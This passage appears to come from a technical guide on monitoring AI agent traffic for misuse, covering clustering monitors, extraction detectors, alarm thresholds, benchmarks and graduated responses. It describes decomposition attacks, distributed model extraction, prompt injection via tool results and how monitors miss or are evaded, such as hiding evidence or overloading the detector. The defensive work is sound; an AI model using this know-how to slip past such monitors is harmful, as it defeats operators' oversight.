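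| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Pooling therefore caught about a fifth more attacks while wrongly refusing the same share of harmless conversations, or caught the same number while wrongly refusing about half as many. There were still many wrongful refusals. A stream with 272 harmful conversations had 27,200 harmless ones, so a rate of 1.47% means about 400 harmless conversations refused, and 4.30% means about 1,170.

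An attack counts as caught even if the refusal comes at its last step, so the researchers separately measured how many harmful steps passed before detection. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the 99th percentile was 25.4 steps for the clustering monitor and 37.2 for the ordinary one. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks, because a missed attack counted at its full length. The clustering monitor caught 85.0% of attacks, while the ordinary monitor caught 68.3% at the setting used.

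For about 99% of requests, the clustering monitor took hardly any longer than the ordinary one. Most of the rest had to wait for the second model.

Six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters then spent two months trying to defeat it, over 2,985 sessions. Their work led to two changes. The final version can match a request to several clusters, because related requests had sometimes landed in neighbouring ones. It also removes duplicates from each cluster and shows the second model only the cluster's most suspicious entries, because ambiguous conversations had stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms.

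The testers also found that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. People who try jailbreaks tend to reuse variations of the same text in new sessions, so those sessions end up in the same clusters. Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because a determined attacker can hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

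### What simulated traffic cannot show

The harmful conversations all came from one attack program and one subject, computer security, while the harmless ones came mainly from ordinary coding and web tasks. Conversations on different subjects are easier to put in different clusters, so the test may have been easier than real traffic, where security companies and university courses do authorised work that closely resembles an attack. According to the monitor's instructions, the policy may block legitimate defensive work. The false positive rates in the table therefore may not apply to a service with many such customers.

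The simulation also had no real relationships between users. In practice, colleagues share templates, and thousands of people can ask about a new software flaw on the same day. Either could fill a cluster with sessions that are related for innocent reasons. Real traffic changes over months, while the simulation's harmless conversations came from a fixed collection.

Finally, the advantage shrank as the number of harmless sessions grew, and harmful sessions in real traffic are probably much rarer than one in 100. Before using the method to refuse requests, an operator could run it on its own traffic and have staff read a sample of the clusters it flags.

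### Testing a whole window of traffic

Clustering looks for small groups of related sessions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) instead test whether a batch of recent traffic as a whole differs from normal traffic. They aim to detect the collection of answers for distillation, which they call model extraction. Each query may look ordinary, but thousands of them can change the mix of subjects in the traffic.

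The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two collections are. An embedding model first turns each query into a vector. A function *k* then gives the similarity of two vectors, from 1 for identical ones to nearly 0 for very different ones. With *x* and *x*′ as different queries from normal traffic, and *y* and *y*′ as different queries from the new window, the squared discrepancy is

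MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If normal queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to each other and the new window has the same mix, all three averages are about 0.30, and the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If the window instead contains many queries on one subject, the average similarity among its queries might rise to 0.36 and their average similarity to normal queries fall to 0.29. The result is then 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.08.

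Batches of harmless traffic can differ slightly by chance, so the operator sets the threshold from harmless traffic alone and doesn't need any examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and set the threshold at the level that 95% of the results stayed below. They then compared each new window of 1,500 queries with 20 harmless batches and averaged the results.

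They tested 14 combinations of extraction queries and normal queries, with three random samples of each:

| Share of extraction queries | Number in a window of 1,500 | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 375 or more | 100% |

The false positive rate is far below the 5% that the threshold might suggest, probably because the threshold came from single comparisons, while each window's score is an average of 20, which varies less. The paper also gives an average detection rate of 90.5%, but that average includes windows with 25%, 50% and 100% extraction queries, where detection was perfect. For a campaign hidden in normal traffic, the 59.0% figure is more useful.

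Detection also needs large windows. In a separate check on five of the combinations, the test flagged 74.4% of 1,500-query windows with a 5% share, but only 1.2% of 100-query windows with the same share. The choice of embedding model mattered less, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.7% across five models.

The normal traffic used for comparison has to be clean. When extraction queries made up 1% of this reference traffic, detection of windows containing 5% extraction queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the reference, the test flagged 62.7% of harmless windows, because clean traffic no longer matched it. The reference therefore needs the same protection as an agent's baseline.

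Liu and colleagues drew their harmless windows from the same collections as the reference, so their tests included little of the week-to-week change in real traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* ran the method on real ChatGPT logs, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of cases, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The method detected 60% of campaigns that used generated mathematics questions, even though the 50 coordinated accounts made up a large part of each week's users.

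Real users cause this trouble because they also act alike. Homework deadlines send many students to the same problems, and a company may run one script from several accounts. The paper proves that this overlap limits detection. Suppose that in one week out of ten, a harmless group sends exactly the queries a campaign would send. A test that uses only the queries must raise an alarm for that group as often as for the campaign. If it catches a share *p* of campaigns, it gives a false alarm in at least 0.1 × *p* of harmless weeks. An operator that accepts false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks therefore can't catch more than 10% of such campaigns with any such test.

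The experiments support this. When 3 or 10 harmless accounts worked through a standard set of mathematics problems, as a customer might to evaluate the model, another test from the same paper raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for a real campaign. The test had detected a shift in subject, which isn't proof of copying.

The paper recommends setting thresholds from whole past weeks, because shuffling individual accounts into artificial weeks would break up the harmless groups that the test has to tolerate. Even then, operators should expect about twice the intended rate of false alarms. The paper found no usable detector when coordinated accounts made up 2.5% of users or fewer.

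That rules out a single test on all of a large provider's traffic, so the provider would have to test smaller groups of accounts separately. An alarm would still identify only a window, so the provider would need the account links or timing tests described earlier to find who was responsible.

### When accounts cannot be linked

Clustering by meaning can also fail when parts of the same project have little in common. A list of unpaid invoices and a letter about a new bank account might land in different clusters. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small model to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same harmful aim, even when their subjects differ. A separate, unchanged model checks each match to avoid flagging honest users who discuss related subjects. The system uses only the content of requests and needs no large model to review them.

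On the team's own collection of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate's recall was above 76% at a false positive rate below 0.2%. The same process generated the harmful examples for training and testing, so these figures may be too favourable. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, included a harder test with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work that the attacks needed. The thresholds were chosen to keep refusals to 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Neither TwinGate nor an adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped any attacks. The adapted monitor may have performed worse than the original, but the result shows how much the measured performance of these methods depends on which harmless requests are in the test.

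Sun and colleagues also proved that an operator who can't link accounts can't tell from the content of requests alone who combines the answers. The missing evidence has to come from identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

Linking some of a campaign's accounts can help an operator find the rest. In one experiment in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, the operator started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and looked for others whose queries departed from normal traffic in the same direction. This search found 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. The experiment assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds, so a real search would find fewer.

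The invoice company's customers sign contracts, so it already has good evidence of who they are. It can pool each customer's sessions and use clustering only to look for customers working together. A service with free registration has to add a cost itself, such as a refundable deposit for each account. A $10 deposit would tie up $53,800 for someone running 5,380 accounts, the size of the network that carried Moonshot's requests. That might deter a lone fraudster, but probably not a company that wants to copy a model.

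## Setting thresholds and testing before enforcement

Most of the detectors described so far produce a score, and the operator has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts on it. The right threshold depends as much on how rare harm is as on how good the detector is.

Suppose a service handles a million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 harmful sessions but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged sessions are harmful. If a reviewer reads 40 sessions a day, at ten minutes each, the service needs about 250 reviewers to check them all.

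In general, if a share *π* of sessions is harmful and the detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 100 harmful sessions would add only ten real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of its current level.

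Ignoring this rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how much it matters for systems that look for computer break-ins. The paper's example is a small installation with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%.

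Axelsson expected staff to ignore such a system. Research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, although nobody had run the same experiments with computer security staff.

Operators usually have to guess the share of harmful sessions. If 1,000 of the million sessions were harmful instead of 100, about 8% of the alarms would be real. An operator should therefore calculate the workload for several plausible shares.

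### A second review

A more careful model can check the detector's alarms before a person sees them. Suppose this reviewing model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%:

| Stage | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the reviewing model | 81 | About 200 | 29% |

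The remaining 281 alarms need about seven reviewers. The extra computing is modest because the reviewing model reads only about 1% of the traffic. Even if each review uses 50 times as much computing as the detector's check, the total rises by only half.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic that blocks attempts to get information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small classifier read everything and sent about 10% of the traffic to a second classifier that used three times as much compute per exchange. Because the small classifier only triggered a closer look, the researchers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

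The table uses a 2% error rate for the reviewing model. But the detector has already flagged the sessions this model reviews, so the harmless ones aren't typical traffic. Many may be authorised security tests or bulk exports that look harmful to any model. If the reviewing model wrongly confirmed 30% of the harmless sessions, 3,000 false alarms would remain instead of 200. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two differently prompted copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs, so they amount to one detector with extra delay. It recommends using a different model provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule about something the first model can't fake. At the invoice company, a program could check whether the payments in a flagged run match real orders.

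Shared errors affect recall too. The detector probably catches the most blatant attacks, so the reviewing model may confirm more than 90% of those. The ten attacks that the detector missed never reach the reviewing model, so the operator should measure it only on sessions that the detector has flagged. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) suggests reporting the share of real alarms that survive and the number lost for each false alarm removed. In the example, the review keeps 90% of real alarms and loses nine while removing 9,799 false ones. It therefore loses one attack for every 1,089 false alarms removed, which saves about 180 hours of reading. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

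### From a review budget to a threshold

The operator can set the threshold according to how many sessions its current reviewers can read. With *B* reviews and *N* sessions a day, the threshold should be the score that a share *B*/*N* of sessions exceeds. Five reviewers can read 200 sessions a day, so a service with a million daily sessions can flag 0.02% of them. To find the threshold, the operator scores a sample of recent traffic and takes the score that 0.02% of the sampled sessions exceed.

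The sample has to be large. In a sample of 10,000 sessions, two would exceed the threshold, so those two sessions would determine where it is set. In a sample of a million, about 200 would exceed it, and chance alone would change that number by roughly 14 in either direction. Real traffic varies more than that, so the sample should include a month-end, and the operator might aim for 160 alarms on a normal day to leave room for the variation.

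With a reviewing model, the operator applies the budget to the alarms that reach people. The 281 alarms in the example are too many for five reviewers. If a stricter threshold lowered the reviewing model's recall to 80% and its false positive rate to 1.2%, the model would pass on 72 real alarms and about 120 false ones. That would fit the budget, but the system would miss nine more attacks.

The operator could also review the 200 highest-scoring sessions each day. The workload would never exceed the budget, but during a large attack some harmful sessions would go unreviewed. The ranking also wouldn't be known until the end of the day, so software couldn't use it to slow an agent while it was working.

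Software can also decide some of the clearest cases so that reviewers don't have to. *SIRF* (2026) describes a model that checks cases a simpler model has already flagged on a live platform. It escalates the most clearly harmful cases, releases the most clearly harmless, and leaves the rest under the original restriction. Each cutoff is set from the scores of its own class. The system escalated about 10% of flagged cases automatically.

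### Several detectors, one budget

The invoice company might run separate detectors for signals such as cost, drift, linked accounts and session content. If five detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and err independently, at least one will flag 4.9% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.99⁵). At a million sessions a day, that is about 49,000 false alarms.

One remedy is to divide the review budget among the detectors. If each of the five may raise 40 alarms a day, the total can't exceed 200, however much they overlap. The shares can start equal, but if the least suspicious alarms from the cost detector are real more often than those from the drift detector, the operator should move reviews to the cost detector until the two rates are about equal. The operator can keep a cumulative-sum test within its share by adjusting its alarm limit.

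Another remedy is to merge alarms about the same run or the same linked accounts. When 50 agents copy the supplier database, reviewers should receive one case with 50 pieces of evidence.

The operator could also require two detectors to flag the same session. Two independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would both flag only about 100 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. But if each had a recall of 90%, they would both catch only 81% of attacks, and they would almost never both catch an attack that left traces in only one kind of data. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), requiring agreement helps when the detectors raise false alarms in different cases, and accepting an alarm from either helps when they miss different attacks.

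Adding up scores avoids a strict choice between the two. The operator works out how rare each score is in ordinary traffic, converts the rarities to a logarithmic scale and adds them. A run in the top 1% for cost and the top 2% for drift gets 2 + 1.7 = 3.7 points, while one in the top 0.1% for cost with typical drift gets 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. The run that is moderately unusual in two ways therefore ranks higher. The operator also uses ordinary traffic to set one threshold on the total, so the number of alarms stays within the budget even if the detectors overlap. Two detectors that measure nearly the same thing will still have too much influence on the total.

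Finally, the operator can wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is wasteful when attackers are rare, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

### Measures worth reporting

Accuracy, the share of sessions that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure of a detector when harm is rare. The detector in the opening example is 99.0% accurate, which is lower than the 99.99% accuracy of a program that never raises an alarm.

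The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, depends on the proportion of harmful sessions in the test. The example detector would have an F1 score of 94% if half of the test sessions were harmful, but under 2% on the service's real traffic.

Four other measures describe a control better. The examples are illustrative figures for the invoice company:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
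|---|---|---|
| Recall at a stated false positive rate | Share of harmful runs flagged, at a threshold that flags a fixed share of harmless ones | 90% of attacks at 0.3% of harmless runs |
| Time to detection | From the first harmful action to the first alarm | Median 6 minutes, 95th percentile 40 minutes |
| Resources spent before detection | Model tokens, money or records used in that time | 18,000 supplier records in the median case |
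| Honest tasks completed | Share of harmless tasks finished, with and without the control | 89.4% with it, 90.1% without |

A false positive rate also needs a unit, such as per tool call or per session. A detector with a 1% false positive rate per tool call will flag about 63% of harmless 100-call sessions, assuming its errors are independent. Any report of recall should include the false positive rate, because lowering the threshold for flagging raises both.

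Average time to detection can look better than it is if the operator includes only the attacks it caught, because a detector that misses every slow attack will seem fast. The operator should report missed attacks separately or, as Brown and colleagues did, count each one's full duration as its detection time. The delay should also be judged by the damage it allows. Fifty agents copying the supplier database read 3,000 records a minute, so a 40-minute delay would expose 120,000 of the 180,000 records.

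### The misuse-monitoring benchmark

The October 2026 *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* measures whether a monitor flags an agent's run at the right time. It contains about 6,200 run records, covering prompt injections that arrive in a tool's result and attacks that a user splits into innocent-looking requests. The benchmark also includes harmless runs and runs in which the agent refuses to cooperate.

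Each harmful run has a harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the action that achieves the attacker's aim. In one run of 72 messages, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within this window. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

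The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, choosing thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless runs. With Gemma 4 as the monitor model, most configurations caught 78% to 96% of the split attacks. But their first flag fell inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of cases. They usually flagged too early, often because of preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

What a monitor was asked to judge also mattered. When Gemma judged the agent's latest action, it caught 99.7% of the attacks that arrived through tools. When it judged the whole conversation for harmful intent, no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%. All the runs in that part of the test contained a hostile instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignored it. Even when judging actions, most models wrongly flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful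 step.

Even the 10% limit on false positives would allow about 100,000 false alarms a day on the service with a million sessions. With a limit of 2%, five of the six tests of the main Gemma monitors had no usable threshold, because too many harmless runs had the highest possible score. If 3% of harmless runs get the top score, any threshold that flags runs will have a false positive rate of at least 3%. The operator should therefore check how many harmless runs get the top score before adopting a monitor.

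The main results also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same harmless runs they used for the test. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered the share of split attacks that Gemma flagged inside the window by about 12 percentage points. One model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated every tool, and the attacks didn't adapt to the monitors, so performance against a determined attacker would probably be worse.

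### How much identical runs differ

To tell whether a control harms honest work, the operator needs to know how much results vary without it. Richard and colleagues recommend running the same task repeatedly with the model version, settings, tools and starting memory fixed. A difference smaller than the spread in those results is not evidence that the control had an effect.

Some agents vary much more than others between runs of the same task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran each task ten times and found that the attempt using the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one using the fewest. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, repeating an identical task gave only a 1.34-fold spread. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 computer tasks five times each. The model succeeded every time on 42, never on six, and had mixed results on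 only two. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that the more expensive a task is, the more its cost varies between runs. An operator therefore has to measure its own agents on its own tasks, and probably needs separate limits for small and large jobs.

A percentile is a steadier basis for a limit than the ratio of the highest token use to the lowest, which tends to grow with every extra repeat. The invoice company could run 30 typical batches 20 times each and divide each run's token use by the median for its batch, which gives 600 ratios. If 95% of them are below 1.65, a batch that normally uses 200,000 model tokens has to exceed 330,000 to be even mildly unusual.

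Small tests can also mislead about quality. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than average scores varied between combinations. With three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A company that tries a new limit on five invoice batches could easily conclude that the limit helps when it does harm.

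### From old logs to live limits

Testing is safest when the operator starts by replaying old call records from the gateway, where mistakes do no harm. The operator chooses a threshold on one month of records and applies it unchanged to the next month. If the operator stores every score, it can try other thresholds later without running the detector again. The rollout should stop if the second month produces more alarms than staff can review, or if the detector misses an incident that staff already know about.

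Another reason to stop is a very small number of different scores, which an operator can spot without knowing which runs are harmful. In the benchmark, one model used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never reached its verdict, so the software recorded the lowest score. The number of different scores fell from 303 to 10, and the monitor's performance fell to chance.

Old records can't show how the detector performs on live traffic, so the next step is shadow mode, in which the detector runs on live traffic and records alarms but limits nothing. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on Anthropic's production traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. At the lower rate, a service with a million sessions a day would still get 500 flags a day.

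Shadow mode should cover at least one month-end. The operator should stop the trial if the daily alarms exceed the review budget, if the detector delays ordinary calls, or if reviewers keep tracing alarms to the same harmless cause. Reviewers who find a real attack should stop it by hand.

Shadow mode gives little information about recall, because nobody sees the attacks that the detector misses. In the opening example, the detector misses ten harmful sessions among almost 990,000 unflagged ones. Staff who read 1,000 random unflagged sessions would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten.

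The operator therefore has to plant test runs that it knows to be harmful or harmless, using test accounts and made-up supplier records. The harmful ones should include a job spread over many agents, a slow rise in reads of bank details and a few very heavy queries. The harmless ones should include a month-end batch, an authorised security test and a run in which the agent refuses a hostile instruction. The reviewers shouldn't know which runs are tests, and the gateway should mark them so that they don't enter any baseline.

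Thirty harmful tests give only a rough estimate of the detector's recall. If it catches 27, its true recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The rollout should stop if even the upper end of that range is below the target, if alarms come only after the damage is done, or if the detector repeatedly flags one kind of harmless test.

Next, the operator enforces the limits on a small share of traffic, perhaps 5% of customers chosen at random, and leaves the rest in shadow mode. It should assign whole customers, and keep linked accounts together, because splitting them would leave part of a coordinated job unrestricted. It then compares how many honest tasks the two groups complete. For a good chance of noticing a fall of *d* in a completion rate *p*, each group needs about

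16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

runs. If agents normally complete 90% of tasks, detecting a fall of two percentage points takes 3,600 runs in each group, and detecting a fall of one point takes 14,400. With 10,000 runs a day, 5% of the invoice company's traffic would supply those in about a week and a month respectively. The real test would take longer, because runs for one customer resemble each other.

The operator should turn the limits off if task completion falls by more than it agreed to accept, or if a customer's urgent work stops and nobody can quickly lift the restriction. It should also turn them off if they trigger far more often than expected from shadow mode, which may mean that restricted agents are retrying and setting off more alarms.

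If enforcement works on the small share of customers, the operator can widen it to 25% and then to all of them, with each stage including a month-end. Attackers may move to accounts without limits in the meantime, so a fall in harm among the restricted customers doesn't prove that total harm has fallen. The operator should repeat the planted tests at each stage and return to the previous share if recall or honest completion drops.

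A new model or a new version of the detector should go through shadow mode again before it replaces the old one. Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it some of the live system's inputs. If the two systems' behaviour starts to differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

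## Choosing a response that fits the evidence

Once a detector is ready for live use, the operator has to decide what an alarm should do to the agent. Blocking every flagged run would stop mostly honest work, because most alarms are false when harm is rare. The operator has milder options, here roughly in order of severity:

| Response | What it can stop | Cost if the alarm is wrong | Evidence that justifies it |
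|---|---|---|---|
| Record more | Nothing yet | Storage, some privacy | One weak signal |
| Slow down | Fast copying, for a while | Late work | One signal that persists |
| Reduce parallel work | Overload, many agents on one job | Longer batches | A strained database, or agents sharing a job |
| Withdraw one tool | One kind of action | Tasks that need the tool fail | Unusual use of that tool |
| Cap spending | Loops, heavy requests | Large jobs stop early | Cost far above similar tasks |
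| Ask for verification or approval | Actions a person would refuse | Staff time and waiting | Any alarm, if the action is sensitive |
| Pause the run | Everything in the run | One unfinished task | Two independent signals, or one strong one |
| Suspend the account | All the customer's agents | All the customer's work stops | Several kinds of evidence and a person's review |

The order depends on the agent's job. Withdrawing email access hardly affects an agent that matches invoices, but it stops all the work of one that chases late suppliers.

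### When a response is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a response would prevent and *C* its cost if the alarm is wrong. The response is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose that wrongly pausing a run costs the invoice company $300 in staff time and late payments, and that pausing a harmful one prevents $20,000 of losses. Pausing is worthwhile if more than 1.5% of alarms are real. In the earlier example, only 0.9% of the detector's alarms were real, but 29% of those confirmed by a second model were. The company should therefore pause a run only if the second model confirms the alarm.

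The pause has already prevented most of the harm, so suspending the customer's account might prevent only another $10,000 of losses. If the alarm is false, suspension might cost $50,000, which is $49,700 more than a mistaken pause. Suspension is therefore worthwhile only if more than 83% of the alarms are real, and here only 29% are. In practice these costs are guesses, and they change with the date, since a mistaken pause costs much more at month-end.

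The right response also depends on the kind of activity:

| Activity | First response | If the evidence gets stronger | What does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents copying the supplier database | One shared allowance for the group | Withdraw bulk reads, then pause all the group's runs | A slightly lower limit for each agent |
| Reads of bank details rising for weeks | Record more and replay old invoices | Require approval for these reads, or withdraw them | A lower limit on all requests |
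| A few very heavy queries | Allow one at a time, with a time limit | Cap the run's spending, then pause it | A lower limit on the number of requests |

### Black's ladder

Black proposes four responses, depending on how unusual an agent's behaviour is. A minor anomaly reduces the agent's rate by 25% and adds logging. A moderate one reduces it by 50% and notifies a supervisor, and a significant one reduces it by 75% and requires manual approval. A severe anomaly stops nearly all requests and starts an emergency response. Agents with an established record get milder treatment.

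Black's post doesn't test the ladder, but the earlier examples allow a rough check. The first results column covers the 50 agents copying 180,000 supplier records, and the second covers one agent that sends only 90-second queries, as fast as its limit allows. The third shows the daily allowance of one account in the alleged Alibaba campaign that Reuters reported, assuming the provider allowed 60 requests a minute. Those accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day.

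| Reduction in the limit | Time to copy the records | Heavy queries running at once | Requests allowed per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 90 | 86,400 |
| 25% | 1 hour 20 minutes | About 68 | 64,800 |
| 50% | 2 hours | 45 | 43,200 |
| 75% | 4 hours | About 23 | 21,600 |
| 95% | 20 hours | 4 or 5 | 4,320 |

A large reduction helps against fast copying, because four hours may be long enough for somebody to look at the alarm. For heavy queries, a limit of one at a time would work better. A large reduction has no effect on the distributed campaign. If the provider reduced the accounts' actual use by 75%, instead of their limit, the campaign would need four times as many accounts or four times as long.

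The agent that reads more bank details each week makes 40 requests a minute, so a 25% cut in its limit of 60 wouldn't affect it. A 50% cut would slow all of its work to 30 requests a minute, and 26% of its tool calls would still read bank details. It would be better to cap those reads at their baseline number and leave the rest of its work alone.

The useful parts of the ladder are therefore the measures that come with the reductions. Manual approval can stop a fraudulent payment however slowly the agent works. Milder treatment for trusted agents is riskier, because someone who hijacks an agent also benefits from its good record. The invoice company could be lenient with a trusted agent about unusual volume, but not about payments or bank details.

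### Limits that adjust themselves

A limit can also move continuously instead of in four steps. Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler adjusts its limit on calls in progress using additive increase and multiplicative decrease, a method that prevents congestion on the internet. The scheduler raises the limit by 0.5 when responses arrive within a target time, and halves it when they are slower or a call fails. A limit of ten falls to five after one error and takes ten good readings to recover. The quick cut gives an overloaded service time to catch up, and the slow recovery avoids overloading it again.

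This rule responds to overload, and an attacker could exploit it if it were used to respond to suspicious behaviour. Suppose the company halved an agent's allowance after each alarm and restored it gradually during quiet periods. An attacker who triggered an alarm each time the allowance returned to full would still get three-quarters of it on average. The allowance should therefore stop recovering partway until a person has reviewed the case.

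The scheduler also includes a circuit breaker, which cuts off a failing service. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, the breaker refuses all requests for ten seconds and then lets one through as a test. If that request succeeds, normal service resumes. An operator could similarly restore a withdrawn tool by first allowing the agent one supervised action.

### Agents that keep retrying

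A refusal can increase the load if agents retry. When a service refuses ten agents at once and all ten retry immediately, the retries arrive together and exceed the limit again. Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler roughly doubles the wait before each new retry and adds a random delay. With a base of one second, successive waits would be 2 to 3 seconds, 4 to 5 and 8 to 9. If the service's response includes a wait time, the scheduler uses that instead.

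The random part never exceeds the base, so agents that fail together would still retry within about a second of each other. The scheduler avoids this burst by passing all retries through one queue. Without a queue, an operator could have each agent pick a random delay from the whole interval, such as 0 to 8 seconds.

Coordinated retries greatly reduced failures when Agyemang and colleagues replayed a run of 11 agents against a simulated service. No agents failed with the full scheduler, seven failed with retries switched off, and nine failed with only a cap on calls in progress. Differences of one or two agents mean little, because the simulated service produced errors at random and two agents failed in another test of the same scenario with the full scheduler.

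Automatic retries are harmful when the operator has refused a call on suspicion. The scheduler retries any request that fails with code 429 ("too many requests") without showing the agent the failure, so a gateway that used this code for a withdrawn tool would trigger useless retries. The gateway should use a different code, such as 403 ("forbidden"), and tell the agent which action is unavailable and whom to ask. Even a refused tool call costs money, because it leads to another model call. At the price used earlier, 100 such attempts with 70,000 cached input tokens each would cost about $5.60.

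### When to lift a limit

If a limit is imposed and lifted at the same score, an agent close to that score will keep switching between restricted and unrestricted. The operator can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for lifting the limit than for imposing it. In the earlier email example, the company might withdraw the email tool when the cumulative sum passes 10 and return it only when the sum has stayed below 3 for a week.

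However, the restriction itself affects the score. An agent without an email tool sends no emails, so its daily count falls from seven to zero and the sum falls by six a day. After two days, the agent's behaviour would seem to have improved. The company should therefore count refused attempts as if they had succeeded, and lift the restriction only when the attempts fall or a reviewer finds a harmless cause.

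Minor limits can expire automatically. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when one of the company's safety classifiers blocks a request and another model answers it instead, the service may send the rest of that conversation to the second model for about an hour before trying the original model again. An expiry time suits a limit on one conversation, but an account suspended for fraud shouldn't be restored without a review.

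### Stopping without leaving a mess

If the gateway pauses an agent after it has sent a payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid, another agent may pay the invoice again. To prevent this, the company can define points where a run may stop, such as after each completed invoice. When an alarm arrives, the gateway lets the agent finish the current invoice, stops it from starting another, and saves a list of what it has done.

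If the payment itself is suspicious, the agent shouldn't finish it. The company can have agents draft each payment for a separate program to send, so that the gateway can hold the draft without losing the rest of the work. The pause also has to cover the whole run, because sub-agents may keep working after their parent stops. Any database records the agent has locked need to be unlocked, or the pause will delay other agents too.

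### When the detector is down

If the detector fails, the gateway can either allow or refuse every call until the detector recovers. In a 30-minute outage, allowing every call could let 50 agents working at full speed copy 90,000 supplier records. Refusing every call would delay about 200 of the company's 10,000 daily runs, and more at month-end.

The company can decide separately for each action whether it continues while the detector is down. Agents could keep reading invoices and matching orders, while payments, changes to bank details and bulk exports wait for the detector or for a person's approval. The token buckets and run budgets keep working because they don't need the detector, and the gateway can tighten them during the outage. Any limit already placed on an agent should stay in place.

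Anthropic's service takes the stricter course with blocked requests, returning the refusal if the second model is overloaded instead of letting the first model answer. The gateway also has to distinguish a missing score from a low one, because software that records a failed check as "not suspicious" allows everything, even though nobody decided that it should. Repeated outages need investigation too, because an attacker may be overloading the detector deliberately.

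### Anthropic's measures against copying

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports measures that Anthropic announced on October 12, 2026, to stop rivals from training models on Claude's answers. These measures mostly restrict what a suspected copier can obtain rather than how fast it can send requests. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* groups them into limits on moving reasoning data, a two-stage classifier, and sanctions for persistent abusers.

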